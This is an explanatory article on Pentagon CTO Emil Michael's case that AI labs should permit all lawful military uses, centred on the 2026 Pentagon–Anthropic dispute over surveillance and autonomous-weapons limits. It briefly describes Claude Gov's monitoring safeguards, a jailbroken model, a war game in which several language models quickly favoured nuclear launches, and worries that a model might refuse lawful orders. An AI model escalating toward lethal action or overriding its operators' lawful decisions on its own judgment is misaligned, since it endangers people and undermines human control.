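# Emil Michael's position that AI labs should permit all lawful military uses

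## Who Emil Michael is and what the Pentagon asked of AI companies

Emil Michael is the US Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He holds that companies selling AI to the military should let it use their models for anything the law permits, without adding restrictions of their own. A contract term that allows this is called an all-lawful-uses clause. Officials and journalists also call it "any lawful use" or "all lawful purposes."

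Michael's position drew wide attention in early 2026, when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the California company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic wanted the military's business but refused to drop its two red lines, which were limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Michael has argued that such limits are "not democratic", that they could leave troops exposed to missiles and drone swarms, and that a vendor that insists on them is a security risk.

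DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’* reports that Michael told journalists in February 2026 that he wants guardrails tuned to military work, "so long as they're lawful". He was blunter in a podcast interview that the military blogger CDR Salamander (2026) transcribed in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*. He compared an AI model to an aircraft, saying that when the Pentagon buys a plane from Boeing or Lockheed, the Pentagon decides where to fly it. On this view, a model is equipment, and the seller has no say in how it is used after the sale.

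### Michael's offices

Michael took office on 20 May 2025, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering's *Honorable Emil Michael sworn in as Under Secretary of War* (2025). The job covers all of the Pentagon's research, development and prototyping. It includes direct oversight of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which develops experimental military technology, and of the Missile Defense Agency. His official biography, the Department of War's *Emil Michael*, also lists an earlier spell at the Pentagon as a special assistant to the Secretary of Defense. ("Department of War" is a secondary name that the Pentagon has used since an executive order of September 2025. Many quotations and case names carry it.)

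Between his two periods in government, he worked mainly in business. He was chief business officer of the ride-hailing company Uber from 2013 to 2017, and the biography credits him with driving more than $20 billion in fundraising there. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Turns to Ex-Uber Executive in Anthropic Feud Over AI* (2026) describes him as an aggressive dealmaker for a start-up that was wrangling with governments, and notes that he is now on the government's side. He has a law degree from Stanford but never practised.

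Michael's job did not include AI at first. On 14 August 2025 Steve Feinberg, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, moved the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office, under him. The CDAO announced the change in *CDAO Re-alignment to USD(R&E) Accelerates AI Transformation at DoD* (2025), and the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) gives the same date. Michael remembers getting the AI portfolio "six months into the job", but it was less than three. He may be thinking of when he sat down with the contracts, since six months in would be November 2025, about when the talks with Anthropic were getting under way.

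His role has since grown. On 4 October 2026 President Trump named four officials to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", which is to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the group, and the other three are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, and Michael (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has no statutory authority and no budget (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), so it gives Michael access more than power. The following month the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, but said that the office's mission had not changed (Military AI, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*,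 2026).

### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

A month before Michael took charge of AI, the CDAO signed agreements with four leading American AI companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million under each agreement but had not promised to spend that much. CDAO (2025), *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies*, published on 14 July 2025, gives the purpose as developing "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps with some independence instead of answering one question at a time.

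Claude had already reached the Pentagon by then through other companies. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* recounts that in November 2024 Anthropic formed a partnership with Amazon Web Services and Palantir, a software contractor with a large defence business. Palantir offered Claude in a computing environment that the Pentagon had accredited for data up to "secret", one level below top secret, according to the news report *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*. From March 2025 the military used Claude Gov, a set of versions that Anthropic made for national security customers, through partners' platforms of this kind. Other defence contractors built Claude into their own products. The terms that later angered Michael therefore reached the Pentagon largely through Anthropic's agreements with intermediary companies.

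Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes it as the first company of its kind to put models on the government's classified networks (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026). In February 2026 the military was using OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models only in unclassified settings, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. All three companies had agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users, and the Pentagon was pressing them to accept the all-lawful-uses clause. A senior official told Axios that one had accepted it. The same official conceded that replacing Claude quickly would be hard, because the other companies' models were "just behind" in specialised government work. Michael has also said that the Pentagon was "single-threaded" on one vendor and needed time to bring in others.

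The order was reversed on the unclassified side. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, an internal platform that offers commercial AI models to about three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model available. About two months later, Michael said the platform had 1.2 million users, who mostly used it to do research, draft documents and build spreadsheets. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reported that in late February Anthropic was the only one of the four companies still not supplying the network.

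### What can limit a model

"Restrictions" on an AI model can mean several things, and the dispute is hard to follow without separating them. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's later lawsuit against the government, described three layers of restrictions in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She included them among the facts that neither side disputed.

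The deepest layer is training, in which Anthropic shapes Claude to follow human values and intentions more reliably. A model trained this way may decline some requests. The next layer is live safeguards, which monitor use of the model for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. The last layer is the usage policy, the vendor's contractual list of uses the customer agrees to avoid.

The commercial version of Claude has all three. Claude Gov differed most in the live safeguards. Its limited monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor could not intervene or change what the model did. A separate version of the usage policy applied to the Pentagon's work, but only as a written promise, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and no direct view of how the military used Claude. Claude Gov was still a trained model, but it was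 tailored to government work. The tailoring matters because the commercial version can refuse prompts from government users. It refused some from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix this.

The Pentagon's demand concerned the contract. The usage policy could not have stopped an officer halfway through a task. The official who spoke to Axios also complained that Claude might unexpectedly block certain applications. With Claude Gov, such a refusal would very likely have come from the model's training rather than from the live monitor or the contract. Neither deleting the usage policy nor adding an all-lawful-uses clause would by itself have changed how Anthropic had trained the model.

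### Two usage policies and "25 pages of restrictions"

Anthropic's public usage policy governs ordinary customers. The Pentagon's platform partners accepted a looser policy, which as of January 2026 permitted uses including foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. But every version of that policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

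Michael's account of what he found is much harsher. In the August 2026 podcast interview, he says he opened the contracts and read that the Pentagon could not use AI for battlefield management or to defend itself from a missile attack. He describes "25 pages of restrictions" and says he wondered whether someone in the Biden administration had failed to read the contracts.

The two accounts may describe different moments. Michael does not say which document he was reading, and Lin's order does not give the length of any policy. Lin records that Anthropic agreed during the talks to remove most of its restrictions, so the list was longer when they began and could well have run to many pages. But the policy's length explains little about why the talks failed, because only two items were in dispute by then, and neither was a general ban on battlefield management. The Trump administration also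 shares the blame with the Biden administration, because it signed the July 2025 agreement with Anthropic when the Pentagon's version of the usage policy already contained both red lines.

CDR Salamander raises a practical complaint that deserves some weight. Anthropic's terms reminded the writer of having to plan operations in Kabul around the conditions that allied governments placed on their troops, some of whom could not leave their base. Long lists of exceptions take up planners' time. Anthropic's two exceptions would take up less, though perhaps more than it seems. The official quoted by Axios saw a considerable grey area around both and thought it unworkable to negotiate individual cases with a vendor.

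### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

At the start of 2026, the Pentagon made what it wanted from Anthropic a rule for every AI vendor. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the Pentagon's senior leaders a six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). Most of it is about speed. Hegseth wanted troops to have new models within 30 days of their public release, and he launched seven flagship projects. One is to build AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). This is close to the use that Michael remembers the contracts forbidding.

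Under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, a colleague of Michael's, 180 days (until 8 July 2026) to put standard "any lawful use" language into any Pentagon contract for AI services. Michael's AI office had to align all existing AI guidance with the memorandum.

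Hegseth also told his staff to treat moving too slowly as more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting a model to do what people intend. Anthropic's objections rested largely on how much anyone could trust Claude with certain jobs, so the two sides disagreed about risk as well as authority.

In a less noticed instruction, Hegseth directed Michael to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules not set by an act of Congress. The obstacles he wanted cleared included testing and certification policies that slow deployment. An all-lawful-uses clause holds the military to whatever rules are in force at the time. Some of those rules are the Pentagon's own, and Michael's board can waive at least some of them.

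### The negotiation by date

The request to Anthropic came before the memorandum. Unless another source is cited, the dates below come from the undisputed facts in the District Court's order.

- Autumn 2025: The Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and to let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions and kept two, the two red lines.

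- 4 December 2025: Michael and Amodei began an exchange of emails that lasted until 4 March 2026. They argued over the substance and traded draft contract language. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong one.

- 24 February 2026: Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. (Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) puts the deadline at 5:01.) If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a legal finding that a supplier's product could be sabotaged or manipulated, which lets the government exclude that supplier. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production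 Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

- 26 February 2026: Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose contractors closer to its own vision.

- 27 February 2026: At 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

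- 3 March 2026: Hegseth made the designation formal, with a memorandum by Michael as its supporting analysis. The letter reached Anthropic the next day, as Amodei (2026) confirmed in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, and the company sued on 9 March.

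## The argument that company limits are undemocratic

Michael made this argument on 19 February 2026, five days before Hegseth gave Anthropic its deadline. He had just addressed the Microelectronics Commons, a consortium of chipmakers, academics and others who work with the Pentagon, when a reporter asked him about Anthropic's contracts. He replied that the Pentagon would not let any one company dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". "That is not democratic," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*.

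Normally, Congress passes laws, the president signs them, agencies turn them into regulations, and the military complies. Michael reasons that a vendor that adds its own limits is therefore making policy for the armed forces, although nobody elected it. His argument applies even to good limits, because it holds that Congress, the president and the agencies should be the ones to set them. But he treats a contract term as a rule that the vendor imposes on the Pentagon, and overlooks that the Pentagon can refuse to sign.

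A week later, after Amodei had rejected the Pentagon's terms, Michael wrote on X that Amodei "has a God-complex" and wanted to "personally control the US Military", as reported in Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO says it 'cannot in good conscience accede' to Pentagon's demands*. The two men were closer on the question of command than this suggests. Amodei wrote on 5 March that operational decisions belong to the military and not to any private company, and that Anthropic's two exceptions covered only broad areas of use. That distinction only partly answers Michael's charge, because a company that rules out an area of use also rules out every operation inside it.

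### Aircraft, constitutions and Google

Michael's comparison with aircraft works better against Anthropic's red line on surveillance than against its red line on autonomous weapons. Boeing tells the Air Force how much weight a plane can carry, but not where to fly it. Anthropic presents its limit on autonomous weapons as a similar warning, because it says Claude is not yet reliable enough. It can't defend the surveillance limit that way, because Claude would probably be good at sorting through records on Americans, which is what worries Anthropic. That limit is like telling the Air Force where not to fly.

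In the August podcast interview that CDR Salamander transcribed, Michael also recalls Anthropic's negotiators telling him that the company had its own constitution. "What about our Constitution?" he asks. Claude's constitution sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. It claims no legal authority, and the two red lines were in the usage policy, so the contrast is mostly a play on words. But behind it is a serious worry that a model trained on a company's values might refuse a lawful order. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech that mostly sides with Anthropic, thinks the Pentagon's concern is legitimate. An all-lawful-uses clause, however, would not change how the model is trained.

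Michael's third comparison is with Google, which withdrew from Project Maven, a military AI programme, in 2018 after an employee revolt. Google later returned to military work, and Michael hoped Anthropic would change its position too. The precedent also shows that the Pentagon can cope with a broader refusal than Anthropic's, which covered only two uses. Google left the programme altogether, and Palantir now runs the Maven Smart System, as DefenseScoop notes.

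### The safeguards Michael wants

Michael accepts that models need safeguards. "We need the guardrails tuned for military applications," he said in February, and he complained about companies that sell AI to the military and then prevent its use for military work. Anthropic's ordinary usage policy gives him some grounds for this complaint. Breaking Defense quotes a passage that forbids tracking people without their consent, including through "battlefield management applications", and the ban covers foreigners as well as Americans. No army could work under that rule, but the Pentagon was already using a looser version of the policy.

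At a Washington Post event on 4 June, Michael said that companies with models that could serve as cyber weapons, such as Anthropic's Mythos, had a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). He wanted these companies to give the government 30 days to examine their systems, and credited OpenAI, Google and "even Anthropic" with agreeing. The arrangement was voluntary, so he was praising companies for accepting a restraint that Congress had not passed. He could reasonably answer that keeping a weapon from hackers is different from keeping it from an elected government, and that the government does the checking in this case. But that would mean he objects to private limits on the government, not to private limits in general.

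Michael's tone hardened in October, when The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reported that he had promised to use export controls and other executive powers against uncooperative companies. The Next Web's *Emil Michael tells The Information export controls can rein in AI labs* (2026) reports that, in the same interview, he cited past limits on exporting encryption and on foreign nationals' use of a technology, and said the Justice Department could also take enforcement action. He said the government had already shown it would act when Anthropic refused to pull back a model that someone had jailbroken (tricked into ignoring its safeguards), and the government imposed export controls within two hours. The effects extended beyond foreign customers. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says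 the government caused two leading American models to become unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June.

That episode concerned a security flaw, so it does not show that Michael would use export controls to force a company to accept the all-lawful-uses clause. But it fits poorly with his February account of how rules are made. Congress has given the executive wide powers over exports, so a two-hour order can be legal. "Cooperation," however, is not a legal standard, and a company could obey every law and still fail to cooperate.

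### Buying records on Americans

Domestic surveillance is the hardest test for Michael's argument, because the law permits a great deal of it. Suppose a military intelligence office buys three sets of records from data brokers. The first contains phone locations gathered through a weather app, with a device number in place of each name. The second contains web browsing histories, and the third contains card payments.

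One phone spends every night at the same house and most weekdays at the same hospital. Few people live at that address and work at that hospital, so the location data can identify the woman who owns it. Matching card payments to the phone's times and locations reveals which card is hers. Browsing records from the same phone show what she reads about religion, guns or the president, and the location data places her at two protests. A patient analyst could always have done this for one person, but a language model can help do it for everyone in the files and write a paragraph on each person's likely loyalties.

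The office has bought each data set lawfully and has never needed a warrant. The government needs "just a procurement contract" to obtain location and browsing data, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance*. The Cato Institute's *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data* adds that agents can combine purchased data with tax, banking and Social Security records to track and predict behaviour. The foundation leans conservative and Cato is libertarian. The Internet Governance Project considers such buying and analysis "perfectly legal" even where the result amounts to mass surveillance. It argues that people used to be protected in practice because there was too much scattered data for anyone to analyse.

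Amodei's reply to Michael is that the law has not "caught up" with AI, as he told CBS News. He warned that the government could use purchased data to build "a picture of the attitude and loyalties of many or most citizens". Pirate Wires (2026) reports both remarks and put the point to Michael in an interview on 5 March. Michael called the issue a red herring and said that AI companies themselves buy databases and scrape the internet at enormous scale, asking "isn't that what you guys do?" He also said "we're not the FBI" and that mass surveillance was not the Pentagon's business.

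The charge of hypocrisy is partly fair, but Anthropic cannot arrest anyone. The remark about the FBI is weaker than it sounds, because the Pentagon has intelligence agencies too, including the National Security Agency (NSA). FEDagent's *FBI Resumes Buying Commercial Data Renewing Debate Over Warrantless Surveillance* quotes Senate testimony in which the FBI's director, Kash Patel, confirmed that the bureau buys commercial data. But two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT (2026), described the breadth of the Pentagon's own data collection in a court brief supporting Anthropic's request for relief.

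Michael's better answer, given in February, is that the country already has "a robust set of laws about surveillance". Executive rules would also hinder the office in the example. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) refers to directives under which intelligence staff need a defined foreign intelligence purpose to handle private information. Handling information about a nurse who goes to protests would not normally serve such a purpose. But the Pentagon wrote those directives and can rewrite them without a vote in Congress, so relying on them means trusting the executive to restrain itself.

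The two sides also use "mass surveillance" to mean different things. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". He seems to have meant surveillance that the law already forbids, while Amodei meant surveillance that it allows. This difference may have decided the talks. *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the talks collapsed after Anthropic insisted on safeguards against mass surveillance.

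### Is a contract term public policy?

A company that declines to sell something is not normally governing anyone. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon may walk away, which would make Anthropic's terms an offer rather than a law. Michael's best reply is that the Pentagon could not realistically walk away in February 2026, when Claude was the only leading model on classified networks. A sole supplier that sets conditions has something like a regulator's power. I think this reply was right at the time, but it supports finding more suppliers, which the Pentagon then did, and does not show that Anthropic had a democratic duty to drop its terms.

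Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, accepts part of Michael's argument. She told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon would have reason to be upset if Anthropic were saying "you have to play by our rules", but she hoped the company was instead asking what the military wanted to do and how to help it do so safely. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, wanted the Pentagon to listen privately to a company that was turning down business for fear of the consequences. CDR Salamander, who defends Michael from outside government, relies on the practical complaint about planning around exceptions, which would apply equally if Congress had written them.

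Congress voted on neither Anthropic's limits nor the all-lawful-uses clause, which came from Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January. Michael can reply that Congress leaves most contract terms to the Pentagon, whose leaders answer to an elected president. But that reasoning also applies to the July 2025 agreement, in which the administration accepted two red lines, as a former Trump official recalls in The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*. Accountable officials were entitled to accept those limits and later change their minds, and neither decision was more democratic than the other.

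### Who decides what is lawful

In practice, "lawful" in the clause means whatever the executive branch's lawyers think is lawful at the time. In February 2025, Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force without explanation and told Fox News that he did not want lawyers who act as "roadblocks". The Associated Press reported both, along with the Pentagon's promise to follow the law.

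Michael also says of the surveillance laws that "we've always complied". The NSA's record casts some doubt on this. From 2006 it collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and successive administrations, with a secret court's approval, held that the Patriot Act allowed this. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that it did not, and Congress voted to end the programme within weeks. Michael could fairly cite the same case for his own side, because judges and legislators fixed the problem without a vendor having to step in. But the correction took about nine years and came only after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the programme's existence. A vendor's limit would apply from the first day, although a vendor that cannot see how the military uses its model has little chance of enforcing one.

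### What Congress did in 2026

Michael argues that Congress should set these limits. Congress took them up in 2026 but had not finished by November. The main vehicle is the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. The act for 2026 settled neither red line, but it ordered the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. The Pentagon's AI office, which is under Michael, leads that work. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that the framework is not due until June 2027 and the assessments of major systems not until January 2028, so some of the rules Michael would defer to do not exist yet.

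Several Democratic senators then tried to write limits into the act for 2027. Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill in March, and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in June to bar the Pentagon from using AI for domestic surveillance and to restrict autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft on 10 June with rules for AI and autonomous weapons. Slotkin said it included her bill (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee*, 2026). But Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, traces most of the wording to another bill and finds it less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. The House version was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon.

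By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, while the Senate's version had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In November, *Defense, 2027*, a budget summary by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, still cited the act by its Senate bill number.

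Other members tried to restrict the data purchases directly. On 13 May the House Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment to stop the government from buying Americans' browsing and location data without going through the courts (Demand Progress' *House Committee Advances Privacy Protections Against Data Brokers* (2026)). In June Lauren Boebert, a Republican, offered a one-sentence amendment to bar the Pentagon from spending money on data about any US citizen (Boebert (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*). These proposals support Amodei's claim that the law has a gap, since members of both parties were trying to close it, and also Michael's claim that elected officials can deal with the matter.

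In one vote that clearly favored Michael's position, a House committee rejected, 25 to 16, an amendment that would have stopped agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology. Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* reports that the vote split along party lines.

AI safety advocates wanted Congress to go further. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, criticised the House draft for failing to strengthen human control of autonomous weapons. ARI's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* also cites the group's own national poll, which found overwhelming concern among voters about government surveillance with AI. An advocacy group's poll calls for some caution, but this one suggests that Anthropic's limits may be popular even though nobody voted for them.

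### What the other labs accepted

After the break with Anthropic, the Pentagon signed more deals with the company's rivals, and by June Michael said the Pentagon had "integrated all the biggest AI companies". Since Hegseth wanted the all-lawful-uses clause in every AI contract, Google and xAI have presumably accepted some form of it.

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon for classified work on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced the designation of Anthropic. OpenAI said it did so mainly because the military needs strong AI models when its adversaries are adopting them, and because it wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the labs. It asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, and it opposed the designation.

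OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes", but the company lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. To enforce them, it runs the models only in the cloud, operates and updates its own safety filters, and keeps security-cleared OpenAI engineers involved. This gives OpenAI more technical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. If private power over military AI is undemocratic, OpenAI's "full discretion" over its filters should trouble Michael more than Anthropic's usage policy did.

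In a post to Anthropic's staff, which leaked on 4 March, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". The next day he apologised for the tone and said that he had written the post within hours of the deal and that it did not reflect his considered views. The criticism has some force against the original contract, which barred only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information and otherwise referred to existing law, but less against the filters, if they work as OpenAI describes.

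On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon strengthened the contract by adding a ban on "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services. The new language would protect the nurse in the example, unless officials argued they had not been tracking her deliberately.

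Anthropic had asked for a ban on bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information, and the Pentagon had refused, according to the Internet Governance Project. OpenAI obtained narrower wording, which the Pentagon can describe as restating what it already believed the law to be. But federal law lets agencies buy such data, so eleven days after Michael called such limits undemocratic, the Pentagon had agreed with a vendor on a limit that Congress had not passed.

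## The argument about autonomous weapons

In the conversation where he called company limits undemocratic, Michael asked reporters to imagine two attacks. In one, a swarm of drones threatens a military base. In the other, China launches a hypersonic missile and "you have 90 seconds to take it down", as DefenseScoop quoted him. If a person cannot react in time, he argued, the military needs another method, and no private company should dictate what that method is.

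Michael gave a fuller version of the argument in the August podcast interview that CDR Salamander transcribed. In one scenario, drones approach a base where a thousand soldiers are asleep, and AI tells the real drones from the decoys and points a laser at the real ones. In another, a missile is flying at Mach 5 (five times the speed of sound) or faster, and the Pentagon has two minutes to destroy it from space.

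At Mach 5, about 1.5 to 1.7 kilometres per second depending on air temperature, a missile covers roughly 135 to 150 kilometres in 90 seconds and 180 to 200 in two minutes. Guam, the nearest large American territory, is about 3,000 kilometres from the Chinese mainland, or half an hour at that speed, so Michael's 90 seconds can't be the whole flight. They could be the last stretch before impact, or the short period after launch when the rocket motor is still burning, which would suit a shot from space. Ninety seconds or two minutes is too short for a meeting but long enough for a trained operator to press a button, and in August Michael himself included "a guy with a joystick" in the scenario.

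The examples show that some defences must be largely automatic, which few people dispute. They are weak evidence on whether a machine should choose people to kill, because the targets in both are machines. Michael would have a stronger example if the drones kept coming from a truck with a crew, a few kilometres away. Destroying the truck would end the attack and kill the crew, and Anthropic's limit would apply if no person approved the strike. An officer would normally have time to approve a strike on one truck. If fifty trucks were hidden in civilian traffic, a commander might well want the machine to choose the targets, but its mistakes would also be most dangerous then.

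### The Pentagon's own rule

Michael said in February that the Pentagon already had "lots of regulations" on autonomous weapons. The main one is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. This includes weapons that a person watches and can stop. Amodei objected to a narrower category, fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on or supervising the attack. Just Security complains that people routinely confuse these categories, and Michael's examples could easily cause the same confusion.

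The current version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgment in advance, by deciding where to switch a weapon on and what it may fire at, so a person does not have to approve every shot.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before troops receive them. As under secretary for research and engineering, Michael is one of the officials who approve development. The directive exempts some defensive weapons from this review. To be exempt, a weapon must have a human supervisor, target objects rather than people, and protect a crewed base, ship or vehicle from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. American warships have carried one such weapon,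 the Phalanx, since 1980. It is a radar-guided gun that can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself.

The drone swarm at the sleeping base is almost exactly the situation this exemption describes. Shooting down a missile from space is harder to call local defence, so a new system for that would probably need the full review. But officials would do the review years before any launch, so it wouldn't use any of Michael's two minutes.

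The directive is also looser than Michael's critics might like. When the Pentagon reissued it in 2023, Breaking Defense reported that it bans no particular type of weapon and found no major new limits, although the document grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new version an "inadequate response" to the ethical and legal risks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. Outsiders also struggle to check how well the policy works, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

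The rule may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). The deadline fell on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. The memorandum's aims include keeping autonomous weapons within the chain of command and making AI reliable and controllable (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The all-lawful-uses clause would cover whatever the revised directive permits.

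International law adds few limits on autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Governments meeting at the UN in Geneva agreed only in November 2026 to start drafting rules, and they did not decide whether the rules will be binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). The same month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

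### Does missile defence need Claude?

Michael's examples support fast automated defence, but they don't show that it should run on a large language model like Claude. Such a model writes its answer piece by piece, often over several seconds, while an interceptor closing on a missile must correct its course many times a second. The classified versions of Claude also ran in Amazon's cloud and on Palantir's platform. Conventional software steers interceptors using radar data, and engineers can test it against thousands of recorded flights. AI is well suited to telling drones from decoys, but the models used are usually small, specialised ones trained on sensor readings. Anthropic's usage policy didn't cover any of this software.

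Michael's own account of how the Pentagon uses AI supports the same conclusion. On stage, just before he gave his February examples, he listed three kinds of use: office work, intelligence and warfighting. His intelligence example was an analyst who could review a million satellite images instead of a thousand. For warfighting, he mentioned simulations, gaps in what the military needs, and the design of new systems. None of these uses involved a language model firing a weapon.

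A language model is more likely to matter in the steps before a shot is fired. Ma (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* that in March 2026 the military was still using Claude in the war with Iran, where AI was helping troops identify potential targets quickly. CSIS wants the rules to treat a software-run kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. This idea exposes a weakness in both Anthropic's position and the Pentagon's. If a model proposes hundreds of targets a day and an officer approves each in a few seconds, a person decides on every attack but exercises little judgment.

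Paul Dean of the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative raised this problem about nuclear weapons in *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Pentagon told the Post that a human would remain involved in every decision to use nuclear weapons. Dean replied that what matters is how far AI shapes the human's decision. In a war game at King's College London, versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had all quickly favoured launching warheads.

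The point about slow language models may not hold for long, because models are improving and engineers can connect them to faster tools. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (September 2026), the D.C. Circuit described how Claude could be deployed so that it "independently identifies and classifies an object as a military target" and then launches a strike. Michael can reasonably plan for that future, but his two examples mostly concern problems that the military began automating decades before language models existed.

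### The disputed phone call

Michael says he put the drone and missile examples to Anthropic in person. He said in August that the company's negotiators thought they could work something out on the drones. For the missile, he said, they told him to call them, and he asked whether they had missed the two-minute window. He says 20 people were listening and the former soldiers among them "were about to lose it".

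Albergotti (2026) had made the story public on 24 February in a Semafor article, *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. People familiar with the administration told him that in early December Amodei had said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during a missile attack. A defence official gave the Post a slightly different version, in which the exchange concerned an intercontinental ballistic missile and took place at a meeting in January.

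Anthropic's spokesman called the accusation "patently false" and said that "every iteration of our proposed contract language" would have let Claude support missile defence and similar uses. People familiar with Anthropic's view also told Albergotti that the company had offered an exception for missile defence. Amodei repeated to Hegseth on 24 February that Claude could help automate it.

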